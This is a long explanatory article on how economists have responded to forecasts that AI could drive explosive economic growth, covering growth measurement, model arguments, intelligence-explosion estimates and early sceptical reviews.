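# How mainstream economists have received forecasts of explosive growth from AI

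## Growth rates and what 20 percent a year would mean

Economic growth is the annual increase in the goods and services an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown about 2 percent a year for well over a century. Some AI researchers and company heads, and a few economists, think advanced AI could raise growth to ten times that rate or more, which is usually called explosive growth. Most economists who have studied the idea think it very unlikely. How much the two sides disagree depends on which growth rate they are discussing and what it measures, because "fast growth" in this debate can mean anything from 4 percent a year to several hundred percent.

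### What the numbers measure

The standard measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Only final goods are counted, to avoid double counting. A loaf that a shopper buys counts towards GDP, but the flour in it doesn't, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour. Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who works on the theory of AI and growth, described GDP more loosely on the podcast Clearer Thinking as a measure of how many useful things the economy is producing. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of every country's GDP. Dividing output by population gives output per person, which is a better guide to living standards and grows more slowly than total output wherever population is rising. If output per person grows 2 percent a year and population 1 percent, total output grows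 about 3 percent, which is roughly the recent pace of the world economy.

Real growth is growth after statisticians have removed changes in prices. If every price doubles and nothing else changes, GDP in dollars doubles but real GDP stays the same. The calculation is harder when some prices fall while others rise, because there is no common unit for adding haircuts to software. Statistical agencies therefore weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. Suppose people spend half their money on software and half on haircuts, and the output of software doubles while the number of haircuts stays the same. Real growth is then roughly 50 percent. If software takes only a twentieth of spending, the same doubling adds about 5 percent. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, said in an interview with the research group Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity". A forecast of 30 percent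 growth is a forecast about this weighted average, and an economy could make a thousand times more of one good while growing by much less than 30 percent.

The last term is total factor productivity, TFP, meaning output per unit of combined labour and capital (capital being machines, buildings, software and the like). Economists get at it by subtraction:

growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

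In the United States, about 60 cents of each dollar of output go to workers and 40 to capital, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a set of economic scenarios the AI company published in September 2026. So if capital grows 3 percent in a year and hours worked grow 1 percent, the extra inputs account for 1.8 points of growth (0.4 × 3 plus 0.6 × 1). If output grows 2.8 percent, the remaining percentage point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Economists usually attribute this remainder to technology, although it also includes anything else that lets people produce more from the same inputs. TFP growth therefore differs from GDP growth, and some of the best-known estimates of AI's effect are estimates of TFP.

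### Compounding, and the record for scale

Because growth compounds, it is hard to judge intuitively what an annual rate implies over many years. An economy growing at a constant annual rate g, written as a decimal, doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula to the rates that come up most often, with today's output set at 1.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
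|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 | 237 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | about 2,600 |
| 100% | 1 | about 33,000 | about 1.1 billion |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) use the 4.7 and 16.6 percent rows to argue that people should first ask how much richer they expect to be in 15 years, then work out the annual growth rate. Growth of less than 5 percent a year would make them twice as rich by then, even though doubling sounds like a lot.

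American output is now a little over $30 trillion a year. Growth of 2 percent would add about $600 billion in the first year, and growth of 20 percent would add about $6 trillion. After fifteen years of 20 percent growth, annual output would be about $460 trillion, several times what the whole world produces now.

In a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson puts growth in output per person at the economic frontier (the countries that already use the best available technology) at about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The United States has grown at roughly that pace for about 150 years, which compounds to a factor of nearly 20. At 20 percent a year, the same increase would take about 16 years, and at 30 percent a little over 11. A child who started school at the beginning of such a period would see, before turning 25, as large an increase as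 the United States has had since the 1870s.

Countries have grown much faster than 2 percent a year, but only while catching up with richer ones. China grew around 10 percent a year for about three decades from 1980. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Cunningham (2025) quotes a comparison by the makers of an AI growth model that puts the peak rates of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century at about 12 percent. These countries could import existing machines and methods, and move farm workers into factories that others had already designed. The world as a whole cannot grow this way, because the economies at the frontier have nobody to copy. Even this catch-up growth, the fastest sustained growth on record, was only about half of what explosive growth requires.

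### Who forecasts what

Three people's figures come up again and again, and they don't say the same thing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given several forecasts, all of double-digit growth. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), the interviewer, John Collison, refers to 10 percent a year as a figure Amodei had already floated. Moll and Imas cite a *New York Times* interview from February 2026 for 10 to 15 percent. That same month Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy". Amodei was arguing that the industry's computing capacity couldn't keep roughly tripling every year, since the economy that pays for it would not grow by anything like 300 percent a year. Amodei also worried that the average might hide growth of 50 percent in and around Silicon Valley and little change elsewhere. Growth at these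 rates would be unlike anything a frontier economy has sustained, as Amodei acknowledges. But only the top of the widest range reaches 20 percent, so economists who respond to Amodei by attacking a forecast of 30 percent are criticizing a higher figure than Amodei's.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more likely to be that person. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay widely read in the AI industry, he writes that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more, and that the economy might well double more than once within a year. Two doublings in a year would be a 300 percent increase, the number Amodei rules out. Aschenbrenner also says several things might hold down the GDP figures. Regulation might keep human lawyers and doctors in place after machines become better at the work, people might prefer human nannies, and society might resist the spread of robot factories.

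Aschenbrenner reprints, as precedent, the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in successive eras: 230,000 years for hunting, 860 for farming, 58 for the early age of science and commerce, and 15 for modern industry. The early estimates are necessarily very rough. On these figures, though, growth of 20 percent a year would cut the doubling time to about a quarter, roughly the same proportion as the drop from 58 years to 15.

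The third forecast is usually presented as the most extreme, though it is also the least clearly worded. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers of a widely shared post to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas take this to mean a doubling every year, or growth of 100 percent, but the phrase they quote gives no interval. Two doublings over the decade would need growth of about 15 percent a year and three about 23 percent, while ten would make the economy about a thousand times larger. A Chinese news summary of Douglas's views, Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic researcher: in the 2030s, ordinary people may live better than today's rich*, is more definite. It says that if spending on computing keeps growing fast, AI's productive capacity could match a second world GDP by the early 2030s. That would be one doubling within several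 years, so yearly doubling is a possible reading of the post, but probably not the safest one.

Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's post, but his own forecasts fall short of explosive growth. *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy* (Phillips, 2026) reports his September 2026 prediction that AI and robots will more than double the global economy in less than ten years. Doubling in ten years takes growth of 7.2 percent a year. Nine days later, Musk guessed that American growth would reach about 4 percent in 2027, or "maybe even more", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Either outcome would still astonish most economic forecasters.

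The threshold for that term varies too. Davidson sets it at growth in GWP of more than 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the same figure but measure it from the highest real GWP of any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disasters. If world output fell by 40 percent and recovered fully within a year, it would grow 67 percent in the recovery year without passing its earlier peak. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, discusses claims of more than 20 percent. Moll and Imas point to a bet that growth in real American GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. The 20 percent figure is ten times the frontier's 2 percent growth per person, and the 30 percent figure is ten times the world's 3 percent growth in total output, so the difference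 between them is less arbitrary than it looks. The choice of threshold still matters, because if American GDP per person grew 18 percent in 2032, the sceptics would lose the bet but Davidson's condition would still be far from met.

### Which economists

The other side is made up of "mainstream economists", a loose label for people who do research in university departments, central banks and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and who publish where the rest of the profession publishes. Surveys group economists in a similar way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) polled academic economists separately from AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public.

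Mainstream economists don't share a single opinion. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, estimates that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.71 percent over ten years. Korinek has published scenarios in which output grows 18 percent a year. Both work at leading universities, and both released these numbers through the National Bureau of Economic Research, the profession's most prestigious working paper series. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calls this a 25-fold difference, but that understates the gap because it compares a ten-year total with a yearly rate. Cunningham converts Acemoglu's figure to 0.07 percent a year, which makes the ratio about 250. The two numbers still aren't strictly comparable, because Acemoglu estimates the effect on total factor productivity over the coming decade, while Korinek calculates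 what GDP would do if machines came to perform all human work within 20 years.

Individual economists have also worked on both modest and extreme growth scenarios. Chad Jones of Stanford co-wrote a paper in which, according to Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Jones also helped Korinek and others build the model behind Anthropic's scenarios, the most extreme of which reaches growth of 15 percent a year. Anthropic gives the matching doubling time as 4.5 years, though at a steady 15 percent it is closer to five. Acemoglu, Moll and other prominent economists commented on a draft. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how far AI could speed up technological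 progress.

Moll and Imas are sceptical of explosive growth but still expect AI to change the economy substantially. They call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, though they accept that nothing in standard growth theory limits growth to single digits. They also describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and regard growth of 4 to 5 percent, more than double the present American rate, as a reasonable baseline.

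Clancy describes the exchange that usually follows a forecast of 20 percent growth. The listener is incredulous because the figure is so far outside experience, and the forecaster replies that the same incredulity would have been wrong in the 1700s. British output per person grew about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652, a pace at which it doubles in roughly a thousand years. By 1850 it was growing at 1.02 percent, some 15 times faster, and doubling in under 70 years. Clancy thinks the parallel is overstated, but it raises a fair question about whether today's economists are repeating an old failure of foresight or have grounds for doubt that their predecessors lacked. The answer depends largely on why they doubt the forecast. They are reasoning as the eighteenth-century sceptic would have if they reject 20 percent simply because nothing like it has ever happened, but not if they reject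 it because they think a particular step in the argument fails, though they may be wrong about that step.

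## The argument that AI could cause explosive growth

The case for explosive growth doesn't need exotic economics. It takes ordinary growth models, changes one assumption about what machines can do, and works out the consequences. It has five premises:

1. Machines come to do nearly every task that people now do, in research as well as in production, at least as well and as cheaply.
2. Machine labour is an accumulable input, meaning that an economy can get more of it by reinvesting output.
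3. No bottleneck holds output back. A bottleneck is a task or resource that production needs, that nothing else easily replaces, and that is slow to improve or expand.
4. Firms invest heavily in the machines and put them to work quickly.
5. GDP records the extra output.

If all five premises hold, the standard equations can give growth of 20 or 30 percent a year, as long as the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce. The second matters most, because labour is the one big input that today's economies can't build more of.

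### Why investment alone can't sustain growth today

Economists usually start from the model that Robert Solow published in 1956. An economy combines capital, K, with labour, L, at a level of technology A:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

The exponents are capital's and labour's shares of American income. If the economy doubles its capital and keeps the same workforce, output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or 32 percent. Raising output by another 32 percent requires doubling capital again, which takes twice as many new machines as the first doubling. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Davidson (2021) illustrates it with laptops in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Handing them out makes people more productive at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use another one.

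Machines also wear out, which economists call depreciation. If an economy invests a share s of its output each year and loses a share δ of its capital, then

growth of capital = s × Y/K − δ

If an economy invests 25 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital a year, and has capital worth three years of output, its capital grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent, a year. With a constant workforce and technology, its output grows by only 0.4 times that, or 1.3 percent. Because capital is growing faster than output, the same rate of investment increases capital by a smaller percentage the next year. Once capital is worth five years of output, the whole 25 percent is needed to replace what wears out, and growth stops.

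In the Solow model, long-run growth in output per person comes entirely from better technology, but the model doesn't explain where technology comes from. Davidson found that most published projections of world output to 2100 similarly assumed that technology would keep improving at a constant rate and treated the future workforce as given. These projections show growth of 1 or 2 percent per person because the modellers assumed it. The past growth they extrapolated is evidence against explosive growth, but their models add no further evidence.

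### What changes when machines replace workers

Under the first premise, a new machine no longer needs a person to use it. Investment buys the laptop and the worker together. In the limiting case of full automation, where machines can do every task, human labour drops out of the equation:

Y = A × K

Doubling the machines now doubles output, however many there already are. A has also taken on a more concrete meaning, the value of what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. Dividing new investment by the existing stock gives the growth rate that Davidson uses for this case:

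growth = s × A − δ

If a dollar of machines produces 33 cents a year (A = 1/3), then with the earlier figures of 25 percent invested and 5 percent depreciation, the economy grows 3.3 percent a year. This growth never fades, unlike in the Solow example, but it is only about as fast as the world economy already grows. So full automation doesn't by itself imply explosive growth. If a dollar of machines instead produces a dollar a year (A = 1) and people invest 35 percent of output, growth is 30 percent a year.

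| Time for machines to produce their own cost | A | Growth with 25% invested | Growth with 35% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1/3 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 years | 1/2 | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 year | 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 6 months | 2 | 45% | 65% |

Someone could accept that machines will do all the work, and that no bottleneck will limit them, and still expect single-digit growth because the machines are expensive. The disagreement would then be about A, the output per unit of capital in a fully automated economy. Nobody can calculate A from today's statistics, because people still do most of the work that today's capital makes possible.

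Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, try to estimate it by asking how cheap an artificial worker would have to be. They keep ordinary capital and labour separate, let investment build both, and hold technology constant. With a labour share of 70 percent, and figures for the American economy of $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, growth passes 30 percent a year if

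cost of one machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate the cost at about $15,000 per worker by dividing a best guess of the human brain's computing rate, 10^15 operations a second, by the rate that a dollar of AI hardware delivers. At that price the inequality holds if people save at least 20 percent of output, a rate that is normal for Western countries and low by East Asian standards. The threshold is easy to reach because the average American worker accounts for about $180,000 of output a year, so a $15,000 substitute would repay its cost within months, even after allowing for the equipment it uses.

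This result depends heavily on uncertain assumptions, though. If the brain does ten times more computation than the best guess, a machine worker costs $150,000, and under the formula people would have to invest their entire output. If it does ten times less, saving 4 percent is enough. Nobody knows the brain's figure to within a factor of ten, or whether AI software will need as much computation as a brain, more, or much less. The $15,000 also covers only computing and electricity, and a machine that replaces a plumber needs a body too. Erdil and Besiroglu also treat depreciation as negligible next to 30 percent growth. If both kinds of capital lost 10 percent of their value a year, the required saving rate would rise from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

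Some of their other assumptions have the opposite effect. Erdil and Besiroglu hold hardware prices constant, although these have been falling for decades, and falling prices have the same effect as a rising A. Robin Hanson built an early model around falling hardware prices in 2001. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, output grows 4.3 percent a year before machine intelligence is widespread, and afterwards at roughly the rate at which computers improve, which Hanson put at 40 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu also tested what happens when investment takes a few years to produce working machines, and found that growth slowed only slightly.

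The saving rate could rise or fall. AI might raise it by concentrating wealth among people who save a lot. But people who expect to be several times richer in a decade have less reason to save now, and many would prefer to spend some of the windfall early. The standard calculation holds the saving rate, s, constant, so it ignores how people's decisions about saving would affect the result.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer another argument that doesn't depend on feedback. If automation greatly raises the level of output within a short period, growth must be high during that period. A tenfold increase over 50 years is growth of 4.7 percent a year, while the same increase over ten years is 26 percent a year. This argument is easier to defend because it requires no claim about what happens after the transition, but it depends heavily on the fourth premise.

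### When AI does the research

So far technology, A, has been held constant while the economy accumulated machines. If A grew 1 percent a year, as total factor productivity did in the earlier American example, it would take about 110 years to rise from 1/3 to 1. It could rise much faster if machines also did the research that raises A.

Economists' leading account of research and growth is semi-endogenous growth theory, which Chad Jones introduced in 1995. Technology improves because people work on improving it, but each advance is harder than the one before, because researchers find the easy ideas first. In symbols,

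annual improvement in A = constant × R^λ × A^φ

where R is research effort, λ measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work, and φ captures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. When φ is below 1, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated from American data that φ is about −2.1 when λ is set to 1. In other words, doubling research effort eventually yields about a third of a doubling in productivity, an increase of roughly 25 percent. To keep productivity growing 1 percent a year, research effort has to grow about 3 percent a year.

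Without AI, semi-endogenous theory implies that growth will slow, because the number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever and population growth is slowing. Davidson gives the theory about a 75 percent chance of being the right explanation of recent growth, and he expects growth to slow over this century without AI. Once machines can do research, the same theory implies that growth will speed up, because higher output can pay for more AI systems, which find more ideas and raise output further.

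Davidson argues that a loop of this kind existed before about 1880, with people in place of AI systems. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, so that extra output made people richer but no longer increased the population. On this view, AI would restore an old mechanism. However, the data for early centuries are poor, and many economic historians prefer to explain the industrial revolution as a single break with the past.

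Whether the restored loop is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas is a matter of adding up two numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A × K^β, where β measures what happens when an economy doubles its machines with the same technology. If it can copy every factory exactly, output doubles and β is 1. If land or minerals run short, β is lower. Growth then speeds up over time, instead of settling at a constant rate, when

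return to research + β > 1

With the return to research of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' data, β needs to be only 0.68. The objection that "ideas are getting harder to find" is therefore weaker than it looks, because the calculation already includes poor returns to research. Combined with copied factories, those returns are more than enough for explosive growth, but the calculation requires machines to do all the work.

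If AI does only part of the work of production and research, the feedback loop may be too weak to cause explosive growth. Davidson models a case in which people still contribute to both, using a pessimistic estimate of how hard new ideas are to find. Growth then accelerates without limit only if capital's share of income exceeds 75 percent in both activities, compared with about 40 percent now. AI that did much of the work but left people earning half of all income would not meet that condition.

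In models like these, output reaches infinity at a definite date. Solow objected to an earlier generation of them by distinguishing a quantity that eventually passes any bound from one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas." Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that this kind will stop applying when the economy nears physical constraints. That seems right, since a model that fails at infinity can still be useful for growth of 30 percent. But it also means that the equations can't be used to predict where the acceleration ends, and nobody has tested them at growth rates near the ones in dispute.

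### Measuring the feedback in AI research

Recent work has concentrated on the AI industry, where machines might take over research first. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Davidson and Korinek, describe a loop in which better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, who then improve the software further. Because the chips already exist, nobody has to build a factory between rounds.

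The starting AI workforce could be the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if AI systems reach the level of human experts at about today's running costs. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) a day, and that current models use around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day.

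Whether progress then accelerates depends on the return to research effort, r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort makes the software 2^r times more efficient. If r = 1, each doubling of effort doubles the effective research workforce, and progress continues at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling more than doubles the workforce, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, each round of improvement adds less research capacity than the next round requires, and the loop dies out.

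In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. Using the average of the parameters behind these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months.

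The evidence behind these numbers is thin, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1. A bigger problem is that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people to design them. Ho and Whitfill put computing at about two thirds of research spending. If the number of researchers grows while the supply of chips stays constant, a simple correction for this divides every estimate by three, so 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. Nobody has measured well how far researchers can get by with small experiments, and knowing that matters more than estimating r more precisely.

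Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that the single number combines. AI has to become able to do more of the tasks that research involves, as well as cheaper to run, because a million mediocre researchers don't add up to one brilliant one. Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns have to exceed 1. Tadepalli's baseline return is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52 for the latter. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulated cases. Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability, since the cases come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and the model omits the shortage of computing for experiments.

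Even a return well above 1 would apply only to AI software, since it measures how quickly AI systems become cheaper and better with a given number of chips. The corresponding figure for the whole economy is the 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, and an economy consists mostly of things that better software doesn't produce directly, such as houses, meals, electricity and medical care. An explosion in software could make the first premise true very quickly, by producing machines able to do almost any mental work, but it wouldn't supply the robots, the power stations or the permission to build them.

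MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the research argument to technology in general. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year, while by their estimate the total mental work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the AI total rivals the human one, they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A hundred years of 2 percent growth compressed into ten is about 22 percent a year. That only just reaches the lower end of explosive growth, and only if new technology turns into output as fast as researchers discover it. They also expect progress to be uneven, since mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while slow or expensive experiments hold back drug development and particle physics.

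### How likely its proponents think it is

Economists had modelled much of this before AI forecasters took it up. In 2020 Trammell and Korinek surveyed the models of AI and growth. In some models growth rises moderately, in others it rises without limit, and in a few, output becomes infinite in finite time. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the main channels are the ones described above: capital that substitutes more easily for labour, automation of particular tasks, and more productive research. The survey showed that explosive growth is consistent with standard theory, but it couldn't show that the assumptions behind it will hold, and some of the literature it covers explains why they might not. For instance, the task-based model of Aghion, Jones and Jones allows explosive growth, but it also allows a few tasks that are hard to automate to limit growth.

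Davidson put the probability of growth above 30 percent a year this century at more than 10 percent. Davidson got this figure by multiplying two estimates: a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and a chance of more than one in three that such AI would then cause explosive growth. Elsewhere in the same report, Davidson gives a probability of about 30 percent for explosive growth by 2100. The two figures are consistent only because "more than 10 percent" is a lower bound.

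The first of those factors now looks low. Davidson wrote in 2021, when AI systems doing research was largely speculative. In 2026 Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and argue that people should take seriously the possibility of AI research being fully automated within a few years. Someone who raised the chance of sufficiently advanced AI to 90 percent and left the other factor at one third would arrive at 30 percent overall. Nearly all the remaining doubt would then be about what such AI would do to the economy, which is a question for economists more than for AI researchers. Davidson's report is also least developed on this question. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth at under a half, but admits to having spent "very little time" on the issue.

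Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident. They review nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for human service, and still see about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They find many of the objections too vague to rule anything out, because the people who raise them seldom say how much growth an obstacle would still allow. That complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to their own side, since a bottleneck that nobody has quantified might hold growth to 25 percent or to 4 percent.

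Epoch AI, where both of them worked, later built a simulation that quantifies some of these obstacles. In the model, described in *GATE* (2025), investors choose how much to spend on chips, AI training and software research, and AI takes over tasks as it becomes more capable. The model doesn't assume an explosion in software. Its central setting implies that doubling spending on software research speeds up software progress by only about 10 percent, a figure based loosely on evidence from a chess program. Tasks in the model are also complements, so the ones that AI can't yet do hold back the rest.

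Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent. They then added three things that should slow growth: AI developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. With 40 percent of tasks automated, growth was still 12 percent a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies, and it still became explosive near full automation.

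There is good reason not to take these surprising results at face value. With its default settings, the model had world output growing 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output, when the largest announced project was $500 billion. Adding the limits on developers' profits and investors' uncertainty lowered the share only to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho suggest that actual investment may be too low, given that the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year and AI could in principle do much of what they are paid for. But investors have strong reasons to look for opportunities of that size, so it is at least as likely that the model omits something they can see. Rapid investment is also what makes the simulated economy grow so fast, so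 an error in the investment figure would distort the growth rate too.

Potlogea and Ho note that, among other omissions, the model has no delay while firms learn to use AI, no separate treatment of robots, and no companies with the market power to restrict supply. But it also leaves out growth in total factor productivity, which would raise output further. They decline to give a single probability, but argue that anyone who puts the chance of 30 percent growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent is probably overconfident. They find the confident sceptics, whom they regard as dominant among economists, harder to understand than those who are confident it will happen.

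## How economists first responded to the forecasts

Confident sceptics may well be the majority among economists, but few have explained their views in print. An economist who finds a forecast of 30 percent growth silly usually sees little reason to write a paper about it. The written record therefore over-represents those who took the idea seriously enough to answer it, and probably makes the profession look more willing to consider such forecasts than it was.

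Economists have responded to forecasts of explosive growth from AI in four ways. Many published growth forecasts for the whole century without mentioning the possibility. Some dismissed the forecasts because the predicted growth was so extreme. Others answered the premises behind the forecasts but still gave explosive growth a low probability. A few answered the premises and came to accept that explosive growth would follow if machines could do all human work.

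### Early replies

One of the first forecasts of explosive growth came from an economist, Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who wrote two papers on the subject around 2000. One was the model of falling hardware prices described earlier. In the other, according to Davidson, Hanson asked what the growth rates of past eras imply about the next one. He tentatively concluded that if the next jump in growth resembled those that came with farming and industry, it would happen before 2100, and world output would then double every two weeks or less. Doubling every two weeks for a year would make the economy about 67 million times larger. Davidson objects that so few jumps can't establish a pattern, which seems right.

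Fifteen years passed before a leading economist examined the idea in depth. In a 2015 working paper, William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won the Nobel Prize for work on climate change, asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a point at which growth runs away. He granted that this could happen in theory, worked out what signs should appear in economic statistics beforehand, and found most of them missing. He described his conclusion as tentative and told readers what evidence would change his mind, which remains unusual.

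In September 2017, the National Bureau of Economic Research brought the question to more economists with a conference in Toronto on the economics of AI. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones contributed the paper with the task-based model mentioned earlier. In that model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, but automating a constant share of the remaining tasks every year raises it permanently. Optimists have since relied on the paper's results for full automation, while sceptics have relied on its results for nearly full automation.

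### Silence

Most long-range forecasters took no account of these papers. Davidson looked at two statistical studies, from 2018 and 2019, that projected income per person to 2100. In their equations, growth varies around a fixed average, estimated from data since 1900. Taken literally, the equations put explosive growth more than 25 standard deviations from the mean, which would make it virtually impossible. But using a fixed average rules out a lasting rise in growth by assumption, much as the projections described earlier do.

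A survey seems to be better evidence, since people can allow for things that equations leave out. In 2018, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus published a survey that asked economists nominated by their peers how fast world output per person would grow to 2100. The average answer was about 2.1 percent a year, and every respondent was at least 90 percent sure that growth would be below 6 percent. Davidson infers that each of them gave explosive growth a probability of less than 10 percent, and probably less than 1 percent.

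The first part of that inference is weak because the survey asked about average growth over 90 years. If output per person grew 2 percent a year for eighty years and then 30 percent a year for ten, the average would still be only about 4.8 percent. Somebody who expected an explosion in the 2090s could therefore have given the same answers. It is much more likely, though, that the respondents weren't thinking about explosions at all. The organizers showed them growth figures for the twentieth century but not for earlier periods, and didn't mention AI. The respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant having studied the subject without specializing in it. One of the organizers had written a paper on the singularity three years earlier, which shows how separate the two discussions were.

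Davidson's list of questions for further research includes why experts rule out explosive growth and what they think of the arguments for it. He evidently couldn't find the answers in their work. Economists remained silent on the subject at least until 2024, when Will Rinehart, in AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, took up the journalist Timothy Lee's plea for more economists to join the discussion.

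### How much outright dismissal there was

Economists at first wrote very little in response to the forecasts. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of his longer study, Davidson (2021) sets out to answer the impression that the idea of such growth is "absurd or economically naive", but he doesn't attribute those words to anyone.

The bluntest rejection by a growth economist came from Vollrath (2023), who asked in *Economic Growth Blog* whether AI would cause explosive growth and answered in the subtitle, "You don't even need to read this. The answer is No." Vollrath then argued that higher productivity need not raise output. Suppose AI lets farmers grow the same food on a tenth of the land. People may prefer to leave the other nine tenths to nature, in which case a huge advance in productivity adds nothing to agricultural output.

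Rinehart's text is again milder than his title, which calls explosive growth science fiction. He thinks AI can revolutionize the world without explosive growth, and that even doubling productivity would be groundbreaking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* replies to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu, calling both studies useful as thought experiments but limited in method. In Marginal Revolution's *Is an Economic Growth Explosion Imminent?* (2024), the blogger shares a sceptical paper but admits to not having read it yet. That paper carefully models three ways AI might help research, simulates them with American data, and suggests that AI alone may not be enough for explosive growth.

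If economists commonly dismissed the forecasts, they did so in conversation. Their written responses mix incredulity with argument, sometimes in the same paragraph, which makes it hard to tell how much of an economist's doubt comes from the argument.

### The reviews of Davidson's report

The best direct evidence comes from economists who read the case for explosive growth closely. Open Philanthropy sent drafts of Davidson's 2021 report to outside experts, and Davidson linked to the reviews that their writers agreed to share. Four of these reviews, all by economists, range from near-certain rejection to lukewarm acceptance. The reviewers weren't representative of the profession, since they were willing to spend hours on the question. They also wrote before ChatGPT was released, and Davidson later revised the report, partly in response to their comments.

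Benjamin Jones, who studies innovation at Northwestern University and had co-written the paper for the 2017 conference, praised the report's balance but called 30 percent growth "very unlikely". He declined to give a number. His main reason was bottlenecks, and his second was the political and practical difficulty of replacing so much equipment so quickly. He also found growth on that scale hard to imagine. At 30 percent a year, he wrote, people would be 1,000 times richer in 25 years, whereas Americans today are about 100 times richer than the level at which people starve. This would require all the progress in human history ten times over.

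The comparison is striking but somewhat unfair, because "ten times over" makes the forecast sound much further from experience than it is. Growth of exactly 30 percent a year gives a factor of about 700 after 25 years, which is between nine and ten doublings. The rise from starvation to present American incomes took between six and seven. Measured in doublings, the forecast still requires an astonishing amount of growth, about 1.4 times all of past progress in 25 years.

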